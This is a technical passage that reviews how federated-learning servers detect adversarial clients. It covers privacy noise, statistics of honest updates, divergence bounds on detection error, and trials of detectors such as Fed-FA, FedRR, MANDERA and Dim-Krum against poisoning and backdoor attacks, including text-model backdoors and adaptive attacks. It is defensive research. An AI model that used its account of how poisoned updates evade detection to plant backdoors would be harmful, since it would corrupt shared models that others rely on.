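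The thesis shows the error rates as heatmaps and describes them without exact figures. When nobody attacked, false alarms were rare at low noise but rose quickly as noise increased, and with masking they were always frequent. When the adversaries sent random models, both false alarms and missed detections increased with stronger noise. But under ALIE, sign reversal and wrong labels, missed detections were frequent at low Gaussian noise, while masking produced many false alarms and few missed detections.

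The thesis presents these results as evidence that stronger privacy makes detection harder. The masking results match the theory, since a masked message carries no information about the sender's update. But the low number of missed detections doesn't show that the detector can tell honest from adversarial updates, because it flags nearly everyone.

The accuracies on test images suggest that this is what happened at high noise.

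| Attack | No privacy mechanism | Gaussian noise, variance 10,000 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.27% | 92.214% | 92.214% |
| Random models | 53.14% | 92.223% | 57.13% |
| Added noise | 93.51% | 92.223% | 90.81% |
| ALIE | 94.79% | 92.223% | 92.216% |
| Sign reversal | 97.31% | 93.108% | 92.216% |
| Wrong labels | 93.18% | 92.223% | 92.216% |

Under four different attacks, nodes with the strongest Gaussian noise reached the same accuracy to three decimal places and the same test loss, 0.299554. That noise, with a standard deviation of 100 in every parameter, should have ruined any model that incorporated a neighbour's message. The most likely explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the thesis, is that every honest node flagged all its neighbours and trained alone, so neither the attacks nor the noise affected its model.

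Other figures fit this explanation. Without an attack, the nodes classified their own training images with 100% accuracy, as a network can when it trains on only about 3,000 images. Masking and Gaussian noise with variance 0.01 gave the same test loss, 0.300480, although they alter messages in different ways. The slightly lower accuracy without an attack also fits, because that average would include all 20 nodes instead of the 18 honest ones. The two additional nodes would need to average 92.13% accuracy, which is plausible for nodes that train alone.

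Sign reversal is the exception. Without a privacy mechanism, accuracy was three percentage points higher under this attack than with no attack, so those runs may have differed in some other setting.

If the nodes did train alone, the stable accuracy at high noise is not evidence of robust collaboration. Isolation lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when nobody attacked, and it protected the nodes from the random models, which otherwise reduced accuracy to 53%. The simulation shows that noise and masking can disable this detector, but it does not test the limit on all detectors, because a detector that accounts for the noise can hold its false-alarm rate at any chosen level, as in the last column of the first table, but with more missed detections.

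### Effects on the trained model

Privacy noise can also weaken defences that never flag anyone. Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, analyse networks in which honest nodes add Gaussian noise to their models and combine their neighbours' models with a robust rule. They rate each rule by a constant ρ, where the rule's result differs from a weighted average of the honest models by at most ρ times the largest distance between an honest model and that average. Noise increases these distances, so adversaries can cause larger errors. A smaller ρ reduces this effect.

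Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, compare the guarantees of several methods that are both private and robust. For one of them, Safe-DSHB, they list an error of order

d/(Gε²) + π/ε² + πM²,

where d is the number of parameters, G the number of honest clients, π the adversarial share and M a limit on the length of gradients. Recruiting more honest clients reduces the first term but not the second, which is the joint cost of privacy and adversaries. Its form matches the √π error in the previous section, since privacy noise makes the spread of honest updates proportional to 1/ε. Islamov and colleagues also note that the published rate of another method, DP-BREM, contradicts a proven lower bound, which they attribute to an unrealistic assumption about the clients' momentum.

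These results concern how well training fits the available data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) examine the *generalisation error*, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. They find that this error first rises and then falls as the privacy noise increases.

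In this setting, honest clients add Gaussian noise to their gradients. The server is given f, an upper bound on how many of its n clients are adversarial. It selects the set of n − f updates whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and averages them.

The attack in the proof has two stages. The adversaries first use the honest clients' noisy gradients to test whether a particular record is in an honest client's data. They then send vectors that depend on the answer, so that one record has a large influence on the final model. More noise helps the adversaries in the second stage, because honest updates spread out and the server's rule accepts more extreme vectors, but it weakens the test in the first stage. The harm therefore grows in proportion to the noise while the noise is low enough for the test to work, and shrinks in inverse proportion to the noise once it is high enough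 to make the test fail.

The proofs assume convex losses. Boudou and colleagues tested the prediction with seven clients, usually one adversarial, and 200 training examples per honest client. The error rose and then fell for logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which the theory doesn't cover, behaved similarly, though its results were harder to interpret.

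A model can have a small generalisation error and still be inaccurate. Enough noise makes a model perform equally poorly on training data and new data. The optimisation error, which measures how far training falls short of the best fit to the data, still grows with the noise. The noise levels in the experiments correspond to ε from about 27 down to 0.11, if η is 0.00001. Boudou and colleagues note that privacy budgets in practice usually lie in the range where more noise still increases the generalisation error.

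## What measured honest updates look like

Most of the worked examples so far assume that honest updates are Gaussian with a known covariance matrix, and that all honest clients draw them from the same distribution. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions on real gradients and, less often, on real client updates.

### Noise in a single parameter

Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise in neural-network training is Gaussian or *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian distribution. In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) trace much of the disagreement to two ways of analysing the same gradients. They held the parameters of LeNet, a small image network, fixed over 5,000 mini-batches and put the gradients in a table with one row per parameter and one column per batch. Each row shows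 how one parameter's gradient varies between batches, and each column shows how the gradient from one batch varies across parameters.

On CIFAR-10, with 62,006 randomly initialised parameters and batches of 100 images, 66.8% of the rows passed a test for normality and none passed a test for a power law, a common form of heavy tail. Among the columns, 81.8% passed the power-law test and only 0.3% passed the normality test. (The paper's text states the rule for p-values backwards, but its figures fit the usual rule.)

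Columns can look heavy-tailed simply because parameters have different scales. Suppose every parameter's noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of parameters and 10 for the rest. About one in 200 of the pooled values then lies more than five pooled standard deviations from zero, compared with fewer than one in a million for a normal distribution. Detection depends on the rows, because P describes how an update varies from one draw to the next.

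Normality is still only an approximation. About 95% of Gaussian rows would pass a test at the 5% level, and the observed share stayed well below that even with batches of 1,000. The share was lower for a pretrained network, at 56.6%. These are also gradients of single mini-batches, whereas a client update combines many steps on one user's data.

### Heavy tails in client updates

Yang, Qiu and Liu (2022) measured whole client updates in *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and estimated the *tail index*, the number a for which the density falls as 1/|x|^(a+1). The variance is infinite when a is below 2. Their estimates were under 1.15 for every number of local steps and every division of the data they tried, and the tails grew heavier as the clients' data differed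 more.

In a separate run with ten honest clients, five sampled per round, accuracy collapsed suddenly when the length of the updates spiked. An honest update can therefore be both extreme and harmful.

The tail index itself is less certain. Yang and colleagues followed a procedure from an earlier study of centralised training. Xie, Tang and colleagues criticise that procedure for fitting one index to all parameters, so differences in scale between parameters could account for part of the result. Finite samples also make tails hard to identify. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) simulates a process with a proven power-law tail and reports that a likelihood-ratio test could not rule out a lognormal distribution, whose variance is always finite.

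The evidence for heavy tails is stronger in language models. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) pretrained a GPT-2 model on web text and found that a heavy-tailed noise model fitted their measurements. They attribute such tails to Zipf's law, by which a few words make up most of a text and most words are rare. They note that noise in image tasks is typically more concentrated. But the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the heavy-tailed account as actively debated.

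### A few directions hold most of the variation

Real gradients also vary far more in some directions than in others. Xie, Tang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, roughly follow

λ_k = λ_1 · k^(−s).

For LeNet on CIFAR-10, s was about 1.3. At that exponent the variance in the thousandth direction is about 1/8,000 of the variance in the first.

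Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, looked for similar structure in client updates. Five clients trained a digit-recognition network with 4,301,080 parameters for 500 rounds, producing 2,500 updates. Far fewer than 2,500 directions accounted for between 95% and 99.9% of the variance. But the calculation pools all the rounds, so this variance includes the movement that every client shares as the model learns. The result doesn't show that differences between clients in one round occupy equally few directions.

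### Differences between clients and between rounds

*FedZMG* (2026) measured the KL divergence between clients' data and the overall distribution. The average across ten sampled clients was 0.24 on EMNIST (handwritten characters) and 1.57 on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). Small samples inflate such figures. A client with 100 images drawn uniformly at random from 100 classes would have a divergence of about 0.57 nats by chance alone.

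These divergences describe data rather than updates, and an update depends on all of a client's examples. If the examples are independent and each contributes 1 nat, the data-processing inequality limits the divergence between the updates of two honest clients with 100 images each to at most 100 nats. The actual divergence may be much smaller, but it could be thousands of times the 0.02 nats that kept an adversary hidden in the earlier examples.

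Evidence on how P changes during training comes mainly from centralised experiments. In the LeNet experiments, the covariance exponent was 1.300 for random parameters and 1.257 after pretraining, so the shape of the noise barely changed. Its size is less stable. The noise grew with the gradient in the language-model experiments of Yu and colleagues, which suggests that honest updates will spread out when the gradient grows and contract when it shrinks. Neither set of experiments followed client updates from round to round.

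### Too few updates to estimate a divergence

To use the covariance formula for the KL divergence, ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, a server has to estimate Σ. The sample covariance of N updates has a rank of at most N − 1. With 50 clients and a million parameters, it gives zero variance to all but at most 49 directions, so it has no inverse. A server that accepted those zeros as the true variances would treat the next honest update as infinitely suspicious, because that update would almost certainly vary in at least one of the zero-variance directions.

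Knowing Σ would not solve the problem. Suppose all million coordinates are independent with a known variance of 1, and the server compares the means of two groups of 50 honest updates. The true divergence is zero, but putting the two sample means into the formula gives about 20,000 nats. The server can subtract this expected error, but the result still has a standard deviation of 28 nats, which is far too large to detect a difference of 0.02.

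Detectors therefore reduce each update to something smaller, and every reduction loses information:

- **Norms** discard direction. If an adversary adds a shift of length 10 to those million coordinates, the divergence is 50 nats and the best test is almost never wrong. A test of the update's length alone has an error of 0.486.
- **Projections** discard everything outside the chosen directions. A thousand random directions would keep about 0.05 of the 50 nats, for an error of around 0.44. Projecting onto the directions in which honest updates vary most keeps those where a shift of given length is hardest to detect.
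- **Ranks** discard size. A client whose score is slightly above the others gets the same rank as one whose score is a thousand times higher. Among K exchangeable honest clients, one round's rank supplies at most ln K nats of evidence on average against an adversary.
- **Single layers** discard the rest of the network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fed-FA*, describe a text backdoor that changes only the parameters representing a few words. A detector that examined only the last layer would miss it.

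If little divergence remains after one of these steps, that type of detector will fail, but the adversary may still be visible to others.

### Fed-FA: divergence from curvature

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution of updates. They ask how different a client's data must be to explain its parameters. Let p be the distribution of all clients' data, q the distribution of one client's data, and δ the difference between that client's parameters and the average. If H_k is the curvature of the loss along parameter k, then for small differences, approximately,

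D(q‖p) ≥ ½ Σ_k H_k δ_k².

This follows from writing q as p(1 + r), where r is a small reweighting of the data. The divergence is then about half the average of r² under p. For the reweighting to move the best-fitting parameters by δ, the average of r times the loss gradient must equal −Hδ. The smallest such r is linear in the gradient, and its average square is δᵀHδ. The same parameter change therefore implies a larger change in the data where the loss curves more steeply.

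The derivation assumes that each client trains to its optimum, that H is diagonal, and that H equals the average outer product of the gradients. The defence also assumes that clean clients have similarly distributed data. It does not cover a client that sends an arbitrary vector, because there may not be any dataset that would produce that vector.

The server cannot see the data, so it estimates H from a few randomly labeled texts, four per class. Such a small sample misses rare words, so the server then uses the average size of clients' updates to adjust the curvature of the word parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say this procedure recovers only relative scales, enough to rank clients but not to measure a divergence in nats. In trials with controlled data differences, the square root of their indicator correlated at about 0.98 with the square root of the true divergence, compared with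 about 0.90 for ordinary distance.

The tests covered four text-classification datasets and three small architectures, with ten clients and one attacker. The average attack success rate across four kinds of backdoor fell from 86.7% under plain averaging to 19.5% with the defence. Replacing the curvature-weighted indicator with ordinary distance raised the rate to 58.5%, so the weighting accounts for much of the improvement. The defence was weaker when clients' data differed.

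With ten clients, the algorithm always keeps the six that look most alike and discards four. Even if it catches the attacker every time, it discards three of the nine honest clients, so the false-alarm rate α is at least one third. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that these false alarms have little effect on accuracy, but the discarded clients' data do not contribute to that round.

Fed-FA's inequality bounds the divergence between data distributions from below, so a high score is evidence that a client's data are unusual. It doesn't establish a limit on detection, because proving that an adversary can hide requires an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of updates.

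### FedRR: ranks without a model of P

Xie, Xian and colleagues argue that "no convincing probabilistic model" describes client updates, because updates are intermediate steps of an optimisation. Their monitor, FedRR, therefore controls false alarms without estimating P.

The server assumes that the first 50 rounds are free of attacks and uses them to find the main directions of honest updates. In each later round, it removes the part of every update that lies in those directions and measures the length of what remains, the *residual*. It ranks the clients by this length, converts each rank to a normal score, and keeps a running total of each client's scores. If a client repeatedly has one of the longest residuals, its total eventually crosses a threshold.

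Xie, Xian and colleagues prove that if all clients' data are independent and identically distributed, every ordering of honest clients is equally likely and the orderings in different rounds are independent. The server can then set the threshold by simulating random orderings, whatever P is. However, the proof assumes that each round's data are a fresh sample. A client that reuses the same data may keep a similar rank for many rounds, which would make false alarms more frequent than the simulation predicts.

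In the experiments, five clients trained the digit-recognition network described above, and one began attacking after round 50. The threshold allowed one false alarm every 30 rounds on average. The table shows the average number of rounds before an alarm, over three settings of the monitor.

| Attack | FedRR | Ranks of update length |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling 1 in 250 examples | 4.4–4.8 | 7.9–8.1 |
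| Adding noise to images | 4.6–5.1 | 8.1–8.4 |
| Adding noise to parameters | 4.1–4.4 | 21.1–22.3 |

The residual is much more useful than total length when the attacker adds random noise to the parameters, because nearly all of that noise lies outside the main honest directions. But at one false alarm every 30 rounds, 500 rounds would produce about 17 false alarms. A stricter threshold would delay detection.

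Because it discards the main directions, FedRR also cannot detect a client that reverses the sign of its honest update. The reversed update's residual has the same length as the honest one's, so the two updates get the same rank, however long the attack continues.

### What the failed assumptions do to detection

Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality hold for any P and Q, so these measurements don't weaken them. The measurements do affect the Gaussian formulas used to calculate the divergence and the exact errors.

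Heavy tails make large shifts harder to detect but have little effect on how detectable small shifts are. The table compares a Gaussian coordinate with a Cauchy coordinate (tail index 1) that has the same quartiles. σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian.

| Shift | KL, Gaussian (nats) | Smallest error, Gaussian | KL, Cauchy (nats) | Smallest error, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.02 | 0.460 | 0.022 | 0.453 |
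| 2σ | 2 | 0.159 | 1.16 | 0.189 |
| 10σ | 50 | 0.0000003 | 4.0 | 0.043 |

Such tails also defeat tests that average a client's values over rounds, because the average of independent Cauchy values is as widely spread as a single value. The log ratios still add up over rounds, but the server can use them only if it knows the distributions. For averages over many clients, *Continuous-Time Analysis of Federated Averaging* (2025) argues that the result is close to normal, but the argument requires finite variance. Covariance tests can fail too. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) notes that with sufficiently heavy tails, sample eigenvalues do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, on which Spectral Sentinel relies.

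Unequal variances can help either the adversary or the server. At the LeNet exponent of 1.3, an adversary can shift its update about 89 times as far in the first principal direction as in the thousandth for the same divergence. An adversary that spreads its changes evenly across directions is easier to detect, if the server can estimate the directions in which honest updates vary little.

Differences between clients make detection harder when the server has to protect every honest client from false alarms. If P, the distribution of honest updates, spreads out after the server sets its threshold, false alarms increase. If P contracts, the server can detect an attack of fixed size more easily, but only if it lowers the threshold to match.

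## Trials of detectors against adversarial clients

Researchers who test a detector choose which clients are adversarial, so they can count its errors. They can then use the inequalities that limit those errors to calculate, from the detector's error rates, a lower bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the honest and adversarial distributions.

### What measured error rates prove

No test can bring α + β below 1 − TV, so a test with rates α and β proves that the total variation is at least 1 − α − β. The two-outcome inequality, with P and Q exchanged, gives

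D(Q‖P) ≥ (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)),

and the original version does the same for D(P‖Q).

| Adversarial updates caught | False alarms | Total variation, at least | D(Q‖P), at least (nats) | D(P‖Q), at least (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The rates in the first row show only that the divergence is at least 0.02 nats, the budget of the well-hidden adversary in earlier examples. By the same formula, the rates Mishra reports for Spectral Sentinel imply a divergence of at least 3.6 nats.

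These limits apply only to the adversary in the trial and to what the detector observed. If the detector compared all the clients over 50 rounds, the limit applies to the joint distribution of everything in those rounds and may be far above the divergence of a single update.

A detector's poor result does not show that better detection is impossible. In the earlier example of a shift spread over a million coordinates, a test based on the update's length had an error of 0.486 although the divergence was 50 nats. A low rate of missed detections also means little by itself, because a detector can achieve it by flagging nearly every client, as in the Delft simulation.

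Measured detection and false-alarm rates are also estimates. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 adversarial updates and 5 of 100 honest ones, all independent. With 95% confidence, its true detection rate is at least 82% and its true false-alarm rate α is at most 11%. These bounds imply a total variation of at least 0.71, instead of the 0.85 given by the measured rates, and a D(Q‖P) of at least 1.35 nats. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 honest updates, α is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero, so the trial doesn't prove that the divergence is infinite.

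In the earlier example, 1% of clients were adversarial, and only about 15% of flags were correct with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. At the same rates, 67% of flags are correct when 10% of clients are adversarial, and 92% when 40% are. Trials often use shares between 10% and 50%, where most flags are correct even for a detector whose flags would mostly be wrong in practice. For half the flags to be correct at a share of 1%, the false-alarm rate α would have to fall to 0.9% with detection still at 90%.

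### How four trials differ

*MANDERA* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector based on ranks. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 defences in their 2025 benchmark. Fenaux and colleagues gave the adversary full knowledge of the defence. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) tested a server that scores clients over several rounds.

| Trial | What the server examines | Does the adversary adapt? | Honest clients' data | Results reported |
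|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Each client's rank in every coordinate | No | Split at random, or by writer | Accuracy; precision and recall during attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Depends on the defence | One attack targets Krum; several imitate honest statistics | Split at random, or with unequal shares of each class | Accuracy and backdoor success |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Distances, angles or lengths, with retraining in some runs | Yes, and it sees the honest updates | Split at random, or with unequal shares of each class | Accuracy and backdoor success |
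| Twarakavi and Nadendla | Each model's loss on the server's own data | Yes, within one family of attacks | Split at random | Accuracy and the error in client weights |

Most of these results cannot be converted into divergence bounds because they do not include α and β. Model accuracy is a poor substitute for them because it may barely fall when a server discards many honest clients. For example, discarding 49 of 100 honest clients with similar data raises the noise in the server's average by only 40%.

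### Ranks instead of gradient values

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, gradient coordinates ranged in size from 10⁻⁴ to 10³, so a few coordinates could dominate any distance between clients. MANDERA avoids this by ranking the clients in each coordinate. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each client's ranks, divides the clients into two clusters by these two values, and flags the smaller cluster.

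With 100 honest clients, a client's rank in any one coordinate is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, with a mean of 50.5 and a standard deviation of 29. The network trained on pictures of clothing had 29,132 parameters, so each update had 29,132 coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, an honest client's mean rank across them has a standard deviation of 0.17. Raising every coordinate of an update by 0.05 of the standard deviation among honest clients moves its mean rank by about 1.4, which is eight times the standard deviation of an honest client's mean rank.

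They checked for independence by testing 100,000 pairs of coordinates for correlation, and the p-values looked uniform. However, a correlation estimated from 100 clients has a standard error of 0.1. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01, about 5.1% of the tests would be significant at the 5% level instead of 5.0%, which a histogram would hardly show. But that correlation would raise the standard deviation of the mean rank to about 2.8, so a shift of 1.4 would be unremarkable.

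The standard deviation of the ranks identifies adversaries whose updates are much more or less noisy than honest ones. If five clients send vectors with very large random values, their ranks lie near 2 or 99 and have a standard deviation of about 48. An ALIE-type attack sends one vector close to the honest mean, so its ranks have a standard deviation of at most about 5.

The trial of the detector MANDERA used four fixed attacks and 100 clients, 5 to 30 of them adversarial. MANDERA found nearly all the adversaries in every case. It wrongly flagged some honest clients when a few adversaries reversed the gradient, particularly near the end of training, when gradients are close to zero. The model's accuracy on handwritten digits stayed between 98.35% and 98.51%, compared with 98.45% without an attack.

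Detection made little practical difference against the ALIE-type attack. All six defences in the trial, including those that do not identify adversaries, kept accuracy within 0.22 percentage points of its level without an attack. Under the default formula, the attack's shift was only 0.04 standard deviations with 5 adversaries and 0.52 with 30.

Results were similar when each client received the digits written by about five people. Differences in handwriting are mild, though, compared with the differences between clients that hold different classes of image.

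Zhu and colleagues prove that as batches and networks grow, honest and adversarial clients converge to two separate points, except in special cases. One exception is an adversary whose Gaussian updates match the honest mean and covariance. Because the paper assumes independent Gaussian coordinates, that adversary's updates follow the honest distribution P.

An adversary's updates can also differ greatly from P while their rank statistics hardly change. Suppose the adversary raises half of the 29,132 coordinates by 0.1 standard deviations and lowers the other half by the same amount. The expected mean rank stays the same, and the variance of the ranks rises by about one standard error. If the coordinates are independent, the divergence is 146 nats, so a server that knew the direction of the shift would almost never be wrong.

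The algorithm always forms two clusters and flags the smaller one, so it would flag at least one honest client in every round without an attack. It could flag almost half of the clients, because clustering algorithms of this kind tend to split a single symmetrical cloud of points near its middle.

### Distances on selected coordinates

Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, asked why backdoors were harder to stop in text models than in image models. In earlier work with one adversary among ten clients, image backdoors succeeded less than 75% of the time under nearly all typical defences. The text backdoors in *Dim-Krum* succeeded more than 95% of the time against most defences.

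Their explanation uses the ratio Δ/σ, where Δ is the shift in one coordinate and σ is the honest standard deviation. Take an honest value C and an adversarial value B, both measured from the honest mean. The server makes an error if B is closer to zero than C, which happens when (B − C)(B + C) is negative. For Gaussian values with equal spread, B − C and B + C are independent, and each has mean Δ and variance 2σ². The error is therefore

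2Φ(Δ/(√2σ)) · Φ(−Δ/(√2σ)).

This is the probability of choosing the wrong client from a pair, so it differs from the average of α and β for a single update.

| Shift Δ | Choosing by distance from the mean | Best choice between the two clients | Smallest average error for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.494 | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| 1σ | 0.365 | 0.240 | 0.309 |
| 2σ | 0.145 | 0.079 | 0.159 |
| 3σ | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.067 |

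The best choice uses the direction of the shift, while distance ignores it. For large shifts, this nearly doubles the error.

For a set of coordinates, Zhang, Su and Sun limit the error of comparing squared distances to

4 Σ σ_i²(σ_i² + Δ_i²) / (Σ Δ_i²)².

Unaffected coordinates add noise to the formula's numerator without changing its denominator. If an adversary shifts 100 of a million independent coordinates by 2σ each, applying the formula to those 100 alone limits the error to 0.0125. Using all million coordinates gives 25, which is useless as a limit on a probability, and the actual error is about 0.42.

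In the Dim-Krum paper's measurements, when the server used every coordinate, the backdoored text client was closer to its neighbours than the median client was, so Krum would have scored it as more normal than the median client. When the server used only a small fraction of the coordinates, the backdoored client was further from its neighbours than the median client. Dim-Krum therefore measures the distance between two clients only on the coordinates where they differ most.

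This selection helps only if the shift is large relative to the noise. In the example above, if the server kept the 0.1% of coordinates with the largest differences, a coordinate would need a difference of at least 4.65σ to be kept. Only about three of the 100 shifted coordinates would qualify, along with roughly 1,000 unshifted ones that qualified because of noise alone.

Dim-Krum and the later Fed-FA (2023) both keep only six of ten clients in each round, so each has a false-alarm rate of at least one third.

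### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers usually test a defence in isolation against a few attacks. Their benchmark combines 15 attacks and 17 defences with two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. It uses a small network for MNIST digits and a larger one, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10 photographs. One algorithm takes a single training pass per round and the other several. A separate test varied the share of adversarial clients, with 5, 10 or 24 out of 50.

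Attacks that imitate honest statistics did much more damage when honest clients differed from one another. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with one pass per round, averaged over the defences.

| Adversarial updates | Data split at random | Unequal shares of each class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Copies of one honest update | 95.9% | 91.2% |
| Within the honest spread in each coordinate (ALIE) | 88.7% | 31.6% |
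| No further from honest updates than honest updates are from one another | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Random Gaussian vectors | 58.0% | 66.2% |

Honest updates lie further apart when clients have unequal data, so an adversary can move its update further and still meet the same condition on distance. Copies of an honest update did little damage whether or not the data were equal.

The two attacks that imitate honest statistics did much less damage on CIFAR-10. With a random split and one pass per round, ALIE only reduced average accuracy from 74.7% to 74.4%. The paper attributes this to a shift too small for that dataset.

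Over all the untargeted attacks on MNIST, six of the 17 defences did worse than plain averaging, which reached 62.4%. These six included Krum (58.4%) and the trimmed mean (59.1%). FLTrust did best, with 92.0%. It trains a reference update on a small clean dataset held by the server and reduces the weight of clients whose updates point in a different direction.

The ranking changed for backdoors, which succeeded 46.3% of the time against FLTrust on CIFAR-10 but 9.0% against Krum. In the same backdoor trials, with one pass per round, Krum's accuracy was 72.6% when clients had similar data and 44.6% when they did not. Krum adopts one client's update, so it performs poorly when no client is representative of the others.

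CRFL barely reduced the backdoor success rate on MNIST, from 76.7% under plain averaging to 76.0%, and did worse than averaging on CIFAR-10. These results do not contradict CRFL's certificate, which assumes a much weaker adversary.

Results for the same defence also vary between studies. In the trial by Zhu and colleagues, FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST fell to 12% when 30 of 100 clients sent random Gaussian vectors. The attack's settings, the server's data and the training procedure can all affect the outcome, so a defence's score in one trial is a poor predictor of its performance in other conditions.

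### Adversaries that know the defence

Most attacks in the benchmark were not designed for the defence they were tested against. Fenaux and colleagues instead gave the adversary the defence's algorithm, its parameters and every honest update in the round. They designed attacks on 13 defences and tested seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. They appear to count a defence as broken once the backdoor works more than half the time.

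| Defence | Adversaries needed to break it | Backdoor success | Result with retraining added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | Unbroken with 8 adversaries; 26.9% success |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 90.5% | Broken by 4; 67.9% success |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8% | Broken by 2; 84.7% success |
| FLAME (clustering by angle, clipping and noise) | 2 | 55.6% | Unbroken with 8 adversaries; 13.7% success |
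| Multi-Metrics (distances and angles combined) | 4 | 98.9% | Unbroken with 8 adversaries; 35.5% success |

Breaking Krum proves that some harmful updates meet its criterion, but another test might still detect them. Trials with fixed attacks can also be misleading. Fenaux and colleagues tested Multi-Metrics with retraining against four attacks from earlier work, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 35.5% of the time. The rate for the fixed attacks is about what a model without a backdoor would produce. If such a model were right 75% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would choose any particular wrong class about 3% of the time.

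The three unbroken combinations are described as "undefeated", although attack success rates reached 37.9% when clients had unequal data. A backdoor that works in a third of attempts could still be serious. When the server added retraining, FLAME's accuracy with eight adversaries fell from 80.1% to 74.9%.

The evidence for these combinations depends on how good the attacks were. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the detector is also the best attack on the detector followed by retraining, because in both cases the adversary does best with the largest deviation that the detector accepts. This assumes that only the size of a deviation matters. Some deviations might survive retraining better than others of the same size, so an adversary that optimised for survival might do better.

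### Evidence over several rounds

An adversary may attack only occasionally so that no single round reveals it. In StratFL, Twarakavi and Nadendla treat this as a repeated game. In each round, the adversary chooses how strongly to attack, from following the protocol to reversing its gradient, and the server chooses how much weight to give each client. Neither sees the other's choice, so each estimates it from the loss on 1,000 labelled examples of its own.

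The server expects an honest client's model to have a loss at least 1% lower than the previous global model's. It converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1 and averages the score over the last five rounds. The score is interpreted as the probability that the client is compromised, but the formula as printed gives higher scores to clients that reduce the loss, so either the formula or the interpretation must be reversed.

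The StratFL trials ran for 50 rounds with ten clients, of which one to nine were adversarial. The server's weights settled within ten rounds. On MNIST, StratFL kept accuracy above 99% with up to seven adversaries. With four or fewer, all the compared methods stayed near 99%, so StratFL had little room to improve on them at the proportions of adversaries most likely in practice.

The weights were least accurate with a single adversary, where the average squared error settled at about 0.010. Twarakavi and Nadendla attribute this error to that one client. If they are right, the adversary kept about a third of an honest client's weight, since an error of 0.32 on one of ten clients gives an average squared error of about 0.010.

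They write that only FLTrust survives an adversarial majority, which conflicts with their statement that StratFL keeps its accuracy when 70% of clients are adversarial. They call FLTrust's reliance on training at the server unreasonable for most deployments, although StratFL also needs labelled data at the server.

The trial's design limits what it can establish about slow attacks, because the server discards its record of a client's behaviour after five rounds and so cannot accumulate the hundreds of rounds of evidence that detecting a small shift may require. This is the other side of the trade-off that Dorfman and colleagues studied.

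The other limitation is the random division of data. An honest client with unusual examples may train a model that does worse on the server's data, and late in training even a typical client may fail to reduce the loss by 1%. Such clients would be given less weight despite being honest, and the trial does not measure how often this happens.

### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these trials used public datasets and simulated clients. Zhang and colleagues name deployed systems, such as Gboard, but give no detection or false-alarm rates for them. The other trials also include no rates from a live system or from training open to outside participants.

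Twarakavi and Nadendla cite a count of 16,200 AI-driven incidents in 2025, more than half of them in healthcare and finance. The count covers attacks in general, so it does not measure the share of federated clients that are adversarial.

An operator could nevertheless limit its false-alarm rate without knowing which clients are honest. If the detector flags a fraction f of all updates and at most a fraction π come from adversaries, then

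α ≤ f/(1 − π).

If at most 1% of clients were adversarial, a system that flagged 0.5% of updates would have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.51%. In a round with 10,000 clients, it could still flag 50 honest clients.

The operator cannot usefully bound missed detections from the flag rate alone, because a low rate could mean either that there are few adversaries or that the detector misses them. The operator could run the detector on simulated adversarial updates without adding them to the model, but this would measure the miss rate β only for the simulated attacks.
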